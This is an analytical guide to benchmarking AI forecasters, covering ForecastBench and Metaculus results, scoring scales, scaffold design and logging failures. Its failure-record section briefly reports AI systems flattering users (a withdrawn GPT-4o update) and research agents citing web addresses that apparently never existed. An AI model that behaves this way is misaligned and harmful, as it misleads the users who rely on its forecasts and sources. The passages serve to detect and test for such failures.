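With σ at 0.10, detecting a gap of 0.009 takes 970 questions when two models are compared directly, about 1,940 in each round when they are compared through one linking model, and about 2,900 in each round through a chain of two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters also worry that each layer of statistical bridging adds uncertainty. Having several models answer both rounds helps, but it doesn't remove errors the models share, such as those from all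 going out of date together.

### Other ways to allow for difficulty

When a prediction market covers a question, its price can be used to measure the question's difficulty. The tester subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so zero means matching the market and a negative score means beating it. If market prices scored 0.06 on the 2024 questions in the example and 0.18 on the 2026 questions, the old model gets +0.04 and the new model −0.02, so the new model leads by 0.06 instead of 0.04. This method needs no linking model, but it assumes that markets were equally good in both years. If traders became more accurate in the meantime, perhaps with the help of AI, a forecaster who hadn't changed would appear to have got worse.

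Head-to-head scores avoid estimating difficulty at all. Metaculus has bots and professional forecasters answer the same question and, if the answer is yes, calculates

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 70% and the event happens, the bots score −15.4. If it doesn't happen, the bots score +28.8, calculated from the probabilities of "no" (40% and 30%). A surprising outcome lowers both sides' accuracy, so much of the question's difficulty cancels out. A peer score compares one forecaster with everyone else who answered the question, so a high score can mean a good forecaster or weak opponents.

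Item response theory, which comes from school testing, also allows for some questions being more informative than others. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability *p*ᵢⱼ that person *i* answers question *j* correctly depends on the person's ability θᵢ and the question's difficulty δⱼ:

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right) = \theta_i - \delta_j$$

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Merkle and colleagues adapted this approach to probability forecasts:

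$$y_{ij} = b_{0j} + (b_{1j} - b_{0j})\,e^{-b_2 t_{ij}} + \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

In this version, *y*ᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, converted to a scale with no upper or lower limit, and *t*ᵢⱼ is the number of days left. The question's easiness moves from *b*₀ⱼ, when the deadline is far away, to *b*₁ⱼ at the deadline. The factor λⱼ measures how much ability helps. It would be close to zero for a question that is mostly luck, which would then count for little in judging forecasters. Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts on 133 questions by 241 people, chosen from a pool of 1,593 because they had answered nearly all of the questions. The method requires estimating four parameters for every question, so it suits a large tournament better than a small team testing five models.

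To compare forecasting scores across years, it is better to repeat the forecasters than the questions. Exam boards link one year's test to the next by repeating a few questions, but forecasting teams can't do this with resolved questions, and repeating open ones doesn't work well either. For example, ForecastBench asked in September 2025 whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but anyone who answers that in 2028 will have three more years of news. Metaculus has given its own bots nearly the same prompt since 2024 while varying the underlying model. The bot using OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner among them in the second quarter of 2025 and came fourth in spring 2026, which is fairly direct evidence that newer models had overtaken it.

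### How ForecastBench changed its scores

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered the same ForecastBench questions as the models, so Karger and colleagues could compare raw Brier scores. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

That comparison was impossible for newer models such as GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 and had no questions in common with the superforecasters. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger announced a switch to difficulty-adjusted scores in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The adjustment uses two-way fixed effects for the template questions and market prices for questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Each type of question counts for half of the overall score. On this scale the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted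 score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

In March 2026, the institute made the Brier Index its main published measure:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100$$

On the index used by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best models 67.9. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't leans the right way every time but scores only 51.

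Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts as the Brier score does. They withdrew the claim on 5 March after readers pointed out the mistake. Suppose the only question is about an event with a 70% chance. An honest forecaster has an expected index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while one who says 100% has an expected index of 70. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten independent questions, honest forecasts were already very close to the best strategy. Honest forecasts do this well because the institute averages the Brier scores first and converts only the average. A team that converted each question's score before averaging would reward exaggeration however many questions it used.

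The index didn't change the rankings, but it moved the projected date on which AI would match superforecasters from March 2027 to May 2027. Both dates came from the same forecasts and differed only because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other. The previous autumn, the institute had projected November 2026. All three projections had 95% intervals more than 20 months wide.

### The parity announcement of July 2026

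In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It compared the accuracy of each of the best systems with theirs and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a high p-value doesn't prove it either. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and acknowledged that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable over time.

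Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system the institute had named as doing so. The data on those questions are thin, partly because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Those 57 count for as much in their overall score as 521 resolved template questions. Dominus gives 95% intervals for both market scores, which imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between them. To be detected 80% of the time, the real gap would have to be about 0.035, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench (0.030).

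Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, objected that the human baseline was two years old. Its post *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with a single snapshot of people who made few updates and worked largely alone, though research shows that teams do better. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even Good Judgment's smallest commercial orders typically involve 16 or more. It adds that AI developers now know which data series the template questions come from and can prepare for them.

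These objections are reasonable, despite the company's commercial interest, because the institute measured how superforecasters did in one exercise, not the best a team of them could do. Nobody knows how much a better exercise would have improved their score. A commenter on a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post complained that the benchmark was biased in the opposite direction, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's members. That complaint is weaker now that Cassi's system combines several models.

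A new round in which superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions would settle much of this. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### What copying the market price would score

Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement included no analysis of whether the top systems were also copying the prices.

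In August 2026, Dominus calculated what a forecaster who only copied would score:

1. The adjusted market score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the due date. For the superforecasters this is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
2. To convert this to an index, the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August. The superforecasters' index is therefore (1 − √0.0596) × 100, or 75.6.
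3. Someone who copied the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3.
4. Entrants see only the older price, whose Brier score is worse by 0.0076. Copying that price gives (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.93.

The arithmetic is correct, and the first step matches Bastani and colleagues' description of the method. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copying score, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below the copying score.

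Because of this calculation, indexes from different months also can't be compared. The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April and 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had stayed at −0.0173. The index fell because the institute adds the question pool's average difficulty to everyone's score, and that average had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077. Good Judgment wrote in April that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on indexes of 75.8 and 80.3. With the same adjusted scores, the AI system's error would have been only about 33% larger on the August scale. The difference in adjusted scores would be about 0.020 in both months, so that difference is the number to quote.

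In Dominus's test, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the few that would seem to by luck. Dominus describes this as the price forecasters were given, but they had been given an older one. Fewer would probably have done significantly worse than that older price. On the leaderboard, 239 entries were at or below the score for copying the due-date price, compared with 204 for copying the older one.

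Using the market as the measure of difficulty also creates a small bias. When a question is harder for the market, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two-thirds as much as the market's. An entrant whose questions happen to be uncertain therefore gets a better score than it should. Dominus estimated that correcting for this would change the superforecasters' result only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

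A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But the price helps models a great deal. ForecastBench runs its own simple baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always saying 50%. An official whose question has no market should not expect models to be as accurate as the leaderboard shows for market questions.

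The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI did as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

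Metaculus runs a live comparison with humans, which ForecastBench lacks. It pays ten professional forecasters to answer some of the questions in its bot tournaments and compares their median forecast with that of the ten best bots, using the average instead for numerical questions. It picks the ten bots by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones doesn't affect the choice. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

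| Season | Bots' average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving what actually happened a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 corresponds to a probability about 0.3% lower.

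The last interval in the table is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. It is wide enough that either team could have had a real lead of several points in the summer. It is also wider than the spring interval, so the smaller gap in summer isn't evidence that the bots improved. Wilson's test of that change gives a p-value of 0.784.

The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be noise. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" in all of its quarterly competitions. That was roughly true of the results published by then, but the spring results, which Metaculus released in September, showed a much smaller gap.

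The series measures the gap between two groups, and both can change. If the professionals now use AI themselves, both teams could have improved even if the gap is near zero. The questions also change every season, and predictable ones leave little room for either side to win. Head-to-head scoring makes the comparison fair within each season, but it doesn't make a 10-point gap in one season equivalent to a 10-point gap in another.

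The result depends heavily on which bots are counted. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the same professionals. Comparisons with the public similarly depend on which people are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots would have ranked 33rd of 1,130 people, in the top 3%, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. It would also have ranked 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on most of the questions, which is below the middle. More specialised systems have done better since. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that enters one of those agents.

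### What to store now

Dominus could recalculate ForecastBench's results because the institute publishes its individual forecasts, including more than 423,000 on resolved market questions. The published averages alone would not have been enough to calculate the effect of copying or explain the fall in the superforecasters' index. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues that AI evaluators in general should release results for every item in as much detail as possible.

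A team should keep at least the following:

| What to store | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Every forecast on every question | Scoring old forecasts by a new rule |
| The time of each forecast | Allowing for questions getting easier near the deadline |
| The full prompt, research notes, model version and settings | Testing another model under the same conditions |
| The market price shown, and the price at submission | Calculating what copying would have scored |
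| Missing forecasts, marked as missing | Telling them apart from real forecasts of 50%, which is what ForecastBench fills in |
| The scoring code and its constants, with dates | Recognising when a score moved because the scale did |

The last item is needed because ForecastBench's leaderboard file contains Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and the Brier Index afterwards, under the same column names. Anyone who plots the whole file as one series will see a huge jump on that date, after which higher numbers are better instead of lower ones.

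The team should also have two or three old models forecast each new set of questions, using the same stored research as the new models so that their out-of-date knowledge matters less. This takes as little as one model call per question. The old models can make their forecasts even after the events have happened, because they can't have learned about them in training. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so at least one should be an open model that the team can download and keep.

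Human forecasts need more planning, because a team has to pay for them while the questions are open. The team also needs enough forecasters and questions to detect small gaps. With ten professionals and 99 questions in its spring results, Metaculus could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. That was enough to show that the bots were behind in 2025, but not to decide who is ahead now.

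## Building scaffolds that survive a change of model

Every bot in the Metaculus tournaments consists of a language model and a scaffold. Replacing the model can be as simple as changing a line of settings. The scaffold may have taken months to build, and its maker has usually adjusted it to the old model's behavior, so a better model may gain less from it or even do worse.

Metaculus gives its own bots a simple scaffold. The scaffold runs one news search, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, has the model forecast five times and combines the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model for the time left until the question resolves, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each answer, and advises giving extra weight to the status quo. In spring 2025, a bot like this placed second out of 96. A year later, the best such bot placed 18th out of 173, according to Metaculus'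 *FutureEval Spring Results*.

Much of the evidence on more elaborate scaffolds comes from *AI forecasting in 2026*, in which Metaculus (2026) combined eleven of its own analyses with about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks.

### From question to forecast

Suppose the question is whether US unemployment will reach 5.0% in the first half of 2027. The scaffold first splits it into smaller questions, such as whether layoffs will rise and whether the central bank will cut interest rates. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, adding researched sub-questions improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

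All of that gain came from better calibration, which a team may be able to get without paying for sub-questions. If simple recalibration had removed the same amount of calibration error (0.018) without affecting refinement, the score would have been about 0.123. This comparison is hypothetical, and with 500 questions some of the measured calibration error is noise, but a team should still try recalibration first.

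The next stage is research. A basic bot searches once, while a better one reads the results and searches again for what is missing. Metaculus cites tests on ForecastBench questions in which the AIA Forecaster did better with repeated searches than with a single one. In a live test, removing search altogether made its Brier score 3.6 times as large. The choice of search provider seems to matter less. Metaculus ran eleven bots in spring 2026 with the same model and different search setups, and the differences between them could easily be noise.

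The scaffold then looks for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For the unemployment question, a program could count how often the rate has risen by the necessary amount within six months. One contributor to *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, a collection of anonymous accounts from the spring 2026 tournament, built a library of such calculations and limited how far the model could move from them. This contributor considered it the most useful part of the bot, but many contributors could not test their ideas extensively.

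After that, the scaffold makes several independent forecasts and averages them. For any set of forecasts of one event,

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

Here *m* is the number of forecasts, *p̄* is their average and *o* is the outcome. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps more when they differ more. If three forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.0967, while the squared error of the average forecast is 0.09. Averaging doesn't reduce the error if three copies of a model all forecast 70%.

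Metaculus recommends three to seven runs with models from different companies. Adding weak forecasters eventually does more harm than good. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against professional forecasters, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse.

When forecasts disagree sharply, another model can read the reasoning behind them and try to reconcile them. The AIA Forecaster used this method and beat a single agent in two rounds of ForecastBench questions, though some of the gain may have come from using several agents. One bot maker used Claude Opus to combine forecasts and found it no more reliable than taking the median. Better research also reduces disagreement. Metaculus cites an experiment in which repeated search reduced the share of cases with a large disagreement from 21% to 6%.

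### Recalibration

The last stage corrects errors that the forecaster makes consistently. The usual method is Platt scaling, which changes a forecast *p* into a corrected forecast *p*′:

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{p'}{1-p'}\right) = a\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) + b$$

A team finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit its past forecasts and their outcomes. The correction makes forecasts less extreme if *a* is below 1 and more extreme if *a* is above 1. A negative *b* lowers every forecast, which helps if the model tends to overestimate probabilities.

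Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3, and the model forecasts 70%. The logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.847, and 0.8 × 0.847 − 0.3 is 0.378. Converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−0.378), or about 59%.

Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gain on yes-or-no questions is larger than the gain from sub-questions, and Platt scaling takes almost no compute. Bots that are already well calibrated will gain less.

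Bot makers still disagree about such corrections, and several abandoned them. This may be partly because some chose a fixed adjustment by hand instead of fitting one to past results. A hand-picked *a* above 1 makes an overconfident model's forecasts worse.

### Which gains are only correlations

Metaculus concludes that the choice of model matters most. This conclusion has good support, since Metaculus runs dozens of bots that differ mainly in their model. It also ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better with higher effort. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 points per question at high effort and 4.6 at standard effort. But a newer model is not always better. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at high effort, although the difference from GPT-5.1 could be chance.

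The main result on scaffolds as a whole comes from autumn 2025, when the top five scaffolded bots beat a plain bot using the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. A 5-point lead corresponds to assigning about 5% more probability, in relative terms, to what actually happened, and an 11-point lead to about 12% more. These were the season's five best bots, so luck probably accounts for some of their lead, and a team that builds a competent scaffold should expect a smaller gain.

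The evidence on individual parts comes mostly from surveys of bot makers, which can only show correlations. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers spring 2026, and several promising correlations from autumn 2025 had almost disappeared by then:

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
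| Explicit base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Upper and lower limits on forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Researching sub-questions | – | +0.24 |
| Averaging several forecasts | – | −0.19 |
| Making forecasts more extreme | – | −0.30 |
| Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | – | +0.42 |

None of the 33 features in the spring survey was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. With about 42 bots, a correlation of roughly 0.3 is significant before that correction, and one or two of 33 features would be expected to reach that level by chance. The survey covered only 48 of the 180 scored bots, and prize winners had to answer it, so the sample over-represents successful bots.

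The −0.19 correlation for averaging is therefore a poor reason to stop averaging. In autumn 2025, 86% of the winners averaged several forecasts. If most bots average, the few that don't can produce a correlation in either direction. I would give more weight to the arithmetic above.

### How long the lead lasts

The plain bots improved by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. A scaffold's gain is therefore worth

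$$\frac{5}{0.9} \approx 6 \text{ months} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{11}{0.9} \approx 12 \text{ months}$$

of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus summarises this as about nine months. A team that builds a system in January and never updates it should expect a plain bot with a newer model to catch up between July and the following January.

In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models trail specialised systems by about six months, the lower end of the 6 to 12 month range. Alexander gives no calculation, but a shorter lead is plausible because ChatGPT and Claude can now search and work in several steps, which provides part of what a scaffold used to add. It is also plausible because the range comes from the most successful bots of one season.

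A scaffold can still be useful after six months, because the calculation compares an old model in a scaffold with a new model outside one. If the team moves its scaffold to the new model and the scaffold still helps, the team regains its lead.

A test in mathematics shows both effects. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems in October. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses several models, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. On the previous batch, whose results Howlett (2026) reported in June in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, ProofCouncil solved seven and OpenAI's model solved five. OpenAI's model alone therefore matched ProofCouncil's earlier score in about four months, but ProofCouncil, which was also using newer models, was still two problems ahead. The problems were different each time and there were only ten, so the results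 illustrate the two effects but don't measure them reliably. ProofCouncil also cost much more to run, at $1,888 compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

In forecasting, the best plain Metaculus bot came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 the following spring, about a tenth of the way down the table both times. The rankings therefore give no sign that scaffolds had stopped helping. But this evidence is also weak, because other bot makers could upgrade their models during the season. Nine of the ten best-placed outside makers in the survey used GPT-5.4, while the best plain bot used GPT-5.1.

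### When six months is worth paying for

A six-month lead is valuable to someone who must decide within those six months, such as the official with three weeks to advise on a rule. It matters less to a foundation that wants to know about infection rates in 2040, which can usually ask now, ask again next year and change its plans if the answer changes. If models keep improving while the scaffold is being built, a two-month build leaves only about four months of the lead.

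The number of questions matters as well. Every respondent to the autumn 2025 survey who had spent at least 80 hours on a bot won prize money, and the top 15 bots cost about $1.40 per question to run. At $100 an hour, 80 hours of work costs $8,000. FutureSearch charged Alexander $8 for one forecast. If the two systems were equally good, building would be cheaper only after about 1,200 questions:

$$\frac{\$8{,}000}{\$8 - \$1.40} \approx 1{,}200$$

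A team would need to ask about 200 questions a month to reach that number in six months. A ministry with 20 important questions should probably buy its forecasts and spend its own time on writing the questions well. This may not apply if the questions depend on confidential documents the ministry can't send to an outside company. Metaculus found no study of how well bots forecast an organisation's internal questions, so the ministry would then have to test its own system.

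### What goes stale

Prompt wording is the most obvious part of a scaffold that might not survive a change of model. Metaculus's *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* used software to search for prompts that improved GPT-4.1's forecasts. The best prompts also helped two other OpenAI models, but not DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Sonnet 4. On 230 questions, Wilson found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.3 with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 and 18.1 with the tuned ones, although differences of this size could be chance. When Metaculus tried one tuned prompt in a live tournament, it did worse than the ordinary prompt even with GPT-4.1, scoring 2.8 points per question against 4.7. But a GPT-4.1 bot with a tuned prompt came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots in spring 2026, ahead of some bots that used much newer models.

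Fixed steps can become unnecessary too. One bot maker started with 13 separate roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts, then replaced them with two models and a weighted average. The simpler version was cheaper and easier to predict. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 helped this bot more than any change to its prompts. Another maker came 20th with a simple bot, added several parts without testing them, and fell to about 63rd.

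Fitted corrections are riskier because they can make a good forecast worse. Suppose a new model is well calibrated and forecasts 70%. The correction from the earlier example would lower this to 59.3% and add (0.70 − 0.593)², or about 0.011, to the expected Brier score. That would cancel most of the average gain Metaculus measured from recalibration.

The evidence that old scaffolds hold back newer models is suggestive but not strong. One bot maker switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring season and blamed a poor result on the model's overconfidence. The old settings may have been wrong for the new model, or the model may have been a worse forecaster. Metaculus acknowledges that its standard prompt may suit some models better than others. A better test would be to run a new model with and without a scaffold built for its predecessor.

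| Part | What to do when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Compare it with a short, plain prompt |
| Fixed steps and roles | Remove them one at a time |
| Recalibration and limits on forecasts | Turn them off, then fit them again |
| Connections to news and data | Keep them, and check that the model can use them |
| Logs and stored research | Keep them, and use them to test the new model |
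| Test questions and scoring code | Keep them, and add recent questions |
| Spending limits | Keep them, and update the prices |

The items in the lower half of the table are less exciting to build but stay useful when the model changes. One team added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, after which the bot submitted 50% for everything. A limit on the cost of each call would have prevented this with any model. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, estimated that the bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions, so software that retries failed calls can improve a score more than a clever prompt. Teams can use logs to test a later model only if they have already recorded them.

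### The day a new model arrives

A team can find out what to keep by running the new model on a few hundred questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff.

1. **Run it bare.** Give the new model each question, the stored research and a short prompt. Do the same with the current model.
2. **Run it in the scaffold.** Use the same questions with recalibration turned off, and let the model search only a dated archive so that it can't find the answers.
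3. **Remove one part at a time.** Run the scaffold without sub-questions, then without repeated search, and so on for base rates, multiple forecasts and reconciliation. Put each part back before removing the next.
4. **Refit the calibration.** Estimate *a* and *b* on half of the questions and check them on the other half. If the correction doesn't help there, leave the forecasts alone.
5. **Switch.** Have the old and new systems forecast the same open questions for a few weeks first. Record the date of the switch and keep the old version in case the new one fails.

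With 300 questions, the first three steps take eight runs, or 2,400 forecasts. The six runs that use the scaffold cost about $2,500, at $1.40 per forecast. The two bare runs should be much cheaper. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 0.016 or more with 300 questions. A part that improves the score by 0.005 may therefore appear to do nothing. The team should drop an expensive part that shows no benefit, but it can keep a cheap one unless the scores clearly improve without it.

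The same limit applies to recalibration. Even if the forecasts vary widely, fitting *a* on all 300 questions would leave a 95% margin of roughly ±0.25, and fitting it on half of them would leave about ±0.35. An estimate of 0.9 would therefore not justify an adjustment.

Forecasting open questions before switching also guards against a bias in tests on past events. FutureSearch points out that a model with more recent training data knows more background about the period, which can improve its research even if it doesn't know the outcomes. The new model's lead over the old one may therefore be larger in these tests than in use.

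Doing all this for every release is impractical because new models come out so often. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models its entrants used in early October. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had both come out in September, so a team that followed only OpenAI and Anthropic would have had at least two switches to consider in a month, before it could finish comparing the first pair of systems on open questions.

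The team could instead run each new model without a scaffold, which takes one call per question, and go through the full procedure every three months or after an unusually large improvement. On a three-month schedule, the team's model would be an average of six weeks behind the newest one. If models improve by 0.9 points a month, that delay lowers the team's score by about 1.4 points per question, much less than the 5 to 11 points that the best scaffolds added.

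## Recording how AI forecasters and research assistants fail

A new model can score better on average than the old one and still make the same serious mistake. A failure record describes one such mistake in enough detail that someone can check later models for it. Many bot makers already do part of this work. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 66% of the winners said they had reviewed their bots' output by hand, and the maker of nostreambot reviews the bot's biggest misses every month.

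Looking only at big misses is a little misleading, because even a well-calibrated forecaster has some, and some forecasts turn out right despite errors in how they were made. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of research agents' successful runs. A reviewer should therefore also read a random sample.

### What a record contains

Take the earlier question about whether the EU would postpone parts of the AI Act. Suppose a forecaster reads about the provisional agreement, concludes that the matter is settled and says 99%. The regulation did become law, so this forecast scores 0.0001, far better than the 0.04 for a careful forecast of 80%. It still belongs in the record, which might look like this (the run counts are invented):

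| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The question, the full prompt with its date, and the stored research |
| Expected behaviour | Recognises that the regulation has not yet been published, and allows for delay or a failed vote |
| Observed behaviour | Treats the provisional agreement as publication and forecasts 99% |
| Versions | Exact model, reasoning setting and scaffold version |
| Frequency | 7 of 20 runs |
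| Severity | High: a squared error of 0.98 if the regulation had failed |
| Test | Repeat the same input 20 times and count the runs that call the regulation published |

The frequency goes out of date with the next model, but the input and the expected behaviour don't.

A failure log needs separate entries for how often a failure occurs and how severe it is. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, gaps in the evidence were the most common error, yet runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with several rarer faults. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) counts 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns in 800 analyses of research runs, or about 16 per analysis. A team can't write up that many, so it makes sense to start with failures that could change a decision.

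The record should include the stage where the mistake began, because later stages can pass it on. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats this propagation as one of four types of hallucination in research agents. When several agents share the work, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers a way to find the source of a citation mistake by sampling up to ten sentences from each agent per report and calculating a separate mistake rate for each.

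### Reading the question

Some of the most damaging failures happen before any forecasting. Because of a units bug, nostreambot lost 80 points on one question, more than half of what it lost by missing ten questions entirely. Ordinary code can catch many such errors, for example by flagging any forecast more than ten times the latest published figure.

Bot makers also repeatedly report that their bots treat open questions as settled and submit near-certain forecasts. Logarithmic scoring punishes this heavily. If a bot says 99%, everyone else says 50% and the event doesn't happen, the bot's peer score is

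$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{0.01}{0.50}\right) \approx -391$$

If the event happens, the bot gains only 68 points. A simple safeguard is to have the model state whether the event has already happened, and cite a dated source, before it gives a probability.

### Research

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. Others had once worked but had since gone offline. A record of failures should separate these two kinds of dead link, because only a link that once worked could have come from real research. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links had ever worked, which suggests that the models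 were making up addresses without retrieving the pages.

An AI forecaster can use a real source that is wrong for the question. Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents, for example, accepted search results without checking them against the question's rules. Outdated news causes similar problems, as it did for all three models on Kota's S&P 500 question.

### Judgement

It takes many resolved questions to detect overconfidence in a forecaster, but in research it can appear sooner, in how a model reacts to one weak result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days for each. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

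The agents completed all the engineering, and the paper describes their first ideas as reasonable. But they rejected or adopted ideas after very small tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

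This is a small study, with five runs including pilots and a later check. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had written their own papers on the same questions. But they gave detailed reasons, and the logs show the same pattern.

Agreeing with the user is another failure of judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. To test a forecaster for this, a team can ask the same question neutrally, then as a user who expects a yes, then as one who expects a no. If the answers are 55%, 68% and 41%, the forecast differs by 27 percentage points depending on which answer the user expects. The user should have no special knowledge, since an expert's opinion would be a good reason to change a forecast.

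### Probabilities that contradict each other

A team can check whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together without waiting for any outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks. These four examples concern a proposed rule:

| Check | What must hold | Incoherent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Adopted 50%, not adopted 60% |
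| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Adopted by June 40%, by December 35% |
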